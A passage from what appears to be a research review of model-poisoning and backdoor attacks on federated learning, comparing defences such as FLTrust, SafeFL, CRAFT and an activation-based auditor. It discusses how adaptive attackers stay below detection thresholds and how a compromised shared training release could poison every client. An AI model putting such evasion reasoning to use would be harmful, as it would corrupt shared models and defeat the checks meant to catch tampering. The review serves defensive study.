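Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an adaptive attack, in which the attackers started from the Trim attack and searched for changes that would do more damage. On all six datasets, the final error was the same as with the Trim attack, to the nearest percentage point.

That could mean that FLTrust limits the damage attackers can do, or that the search was weak. The search did work in some conditions. When 60% of the server's examples came from a single class, the error on a set of tissue images was 20% with the Trim attack and 89% with the adaptive one. But the search optimized the damage in each round separately, so it did not test attacks that build up over many rounds. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

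*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tests detectors against an adaptive attack from earlier research, with 30% of clients malicious. SafeFL-CL, the version of SafeFL that groups clients by their loss on synthetic examples, classified 94% to 97% of clients correctly. FLTrust classified 70% to 79% correctly, hardly better than the 70% a detector would score by accepting every client. FLTrust's global model reached 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, compared with 81% without an attack. These figures deserve limited weight because they come from the same experiments as the impossible results for SafeFL-ML.

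We can infer little about the auditor from either set of results, because attackers have to evade it differently. An attacker evades FLTrust by choosing a plausible update direction, and SafeFL by keeping its loss close to other clients' losses. To evade the auditor, it has to keep enough activation patterns within a fixed boundary. GeminiGuard is more similar to the auditor because it also examines activations, but it compares clients with one another, so a group of attackers can shift its standard. The auditor's boundary doesn't shift, so an attacker who knows it can plan around it.

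### Does looking normal limit the damage?

People often reply to these concerns that an attacker who has to look normal can do little harm. Shome and Eiers (2026) make this argument for their defence, CRAFT, in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*. The server compresses each update with a method that loses a little information, then measures changes such as the size of the error and the number of values near zero. It gives less weight to clients whose measurements are far from the majority's. Shome and Eiers argue that a change too small to affect these measurements is also less likely to affect the global model.

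The tests of CRAFT used 25 clients, nine of them malicious, with IID data, and the attacks included PoisonedFL. CRAFT achieved the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 points of the best method in the others. Under PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10% with plain averaging and 57% with CRAFT. Krum also reached 57%, another sign that PoisonedFL's success depends heavily on the setting.

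How unusual an update looks is only a rough guide to the damage it can do. In the same tests, an attack called Min-Max, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones, produced the weakest signal of the attacks in one comparison of compressors. Yet it reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 to 19%, compared with 58% for CRAFT. On Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging still reached 82% under the same attack.

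Shome and Eiers also let an attacker adapt to CRAFT, but only by changing the strength of one existing attack. This had little effect on accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of customer purchases, but lowered it more on Fashion-MNIST. Searching over one number leaves out most of what an informed attacker could try. CRAFT doesn't record activations, and Shome and Eiers didn't test it against backdoors.

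The argument that small undetected changes do little harm is most convincing for a lone attacker who wants to make the global model worse at everything. The server averages that attacker's change with honest updates, which shrinks it further. The argument is weaker for a group whose small changes add up, and weakest for backdoors, which do damage on inputs the auditor never examines.

### How many clients an attacker can control

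According to Mouri and colleagues, earlier research suggests that a successful attack usually needs about 20% of the clients. In a federation of a million phones, that is 200,000 devices. In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that coordinating so many devices would be too costly and too easy to detect. Mouri and colleagues say the paper concluded that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems.

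Later attacks are designed to avoid these difficulties. PoisonedFL uses fake clients, which Xie and colleagues say an attacker can simulate on a laptop with phone emulators. A server can stop many of these clients by checking who is joining. XFED is instead designed for real devices infected with malware, each acting alone. Mouri and colleagues found that making 5% of clients malicious was enough to break five defences on MNIST.

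Even 5% of a million phones is 50,000, though, and their own large simulation had 10,000 malicious clients out of 50,000. Khan and colleagues found that even plain averaging can still work when fewer than 2% of clients are malicious. The sceptical view from 2022 therefore still looks reasonable for phone networks that verify their clients, but not for those that let anyone register thousands of accounts.

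One compromised client makes up 10% of a federation of ten hospitals, or a third of a federation of three. Mouri and colleagues consider collusion between organisations unrealistic, because an attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks. For hospitals, a single client with a backdoor is therefore a more pressing concern than many clients making small changes.

If all ten hospitals use the same training program, a compromised release of it could poison every client's model update at once. Defences that rely on an honest majority would fail, but the auditor could still reject every update if the poisoning were obvious. If each update instead stayed just below the auditor's threshold, the server would accept all ten, with no honest updates to dilute them.
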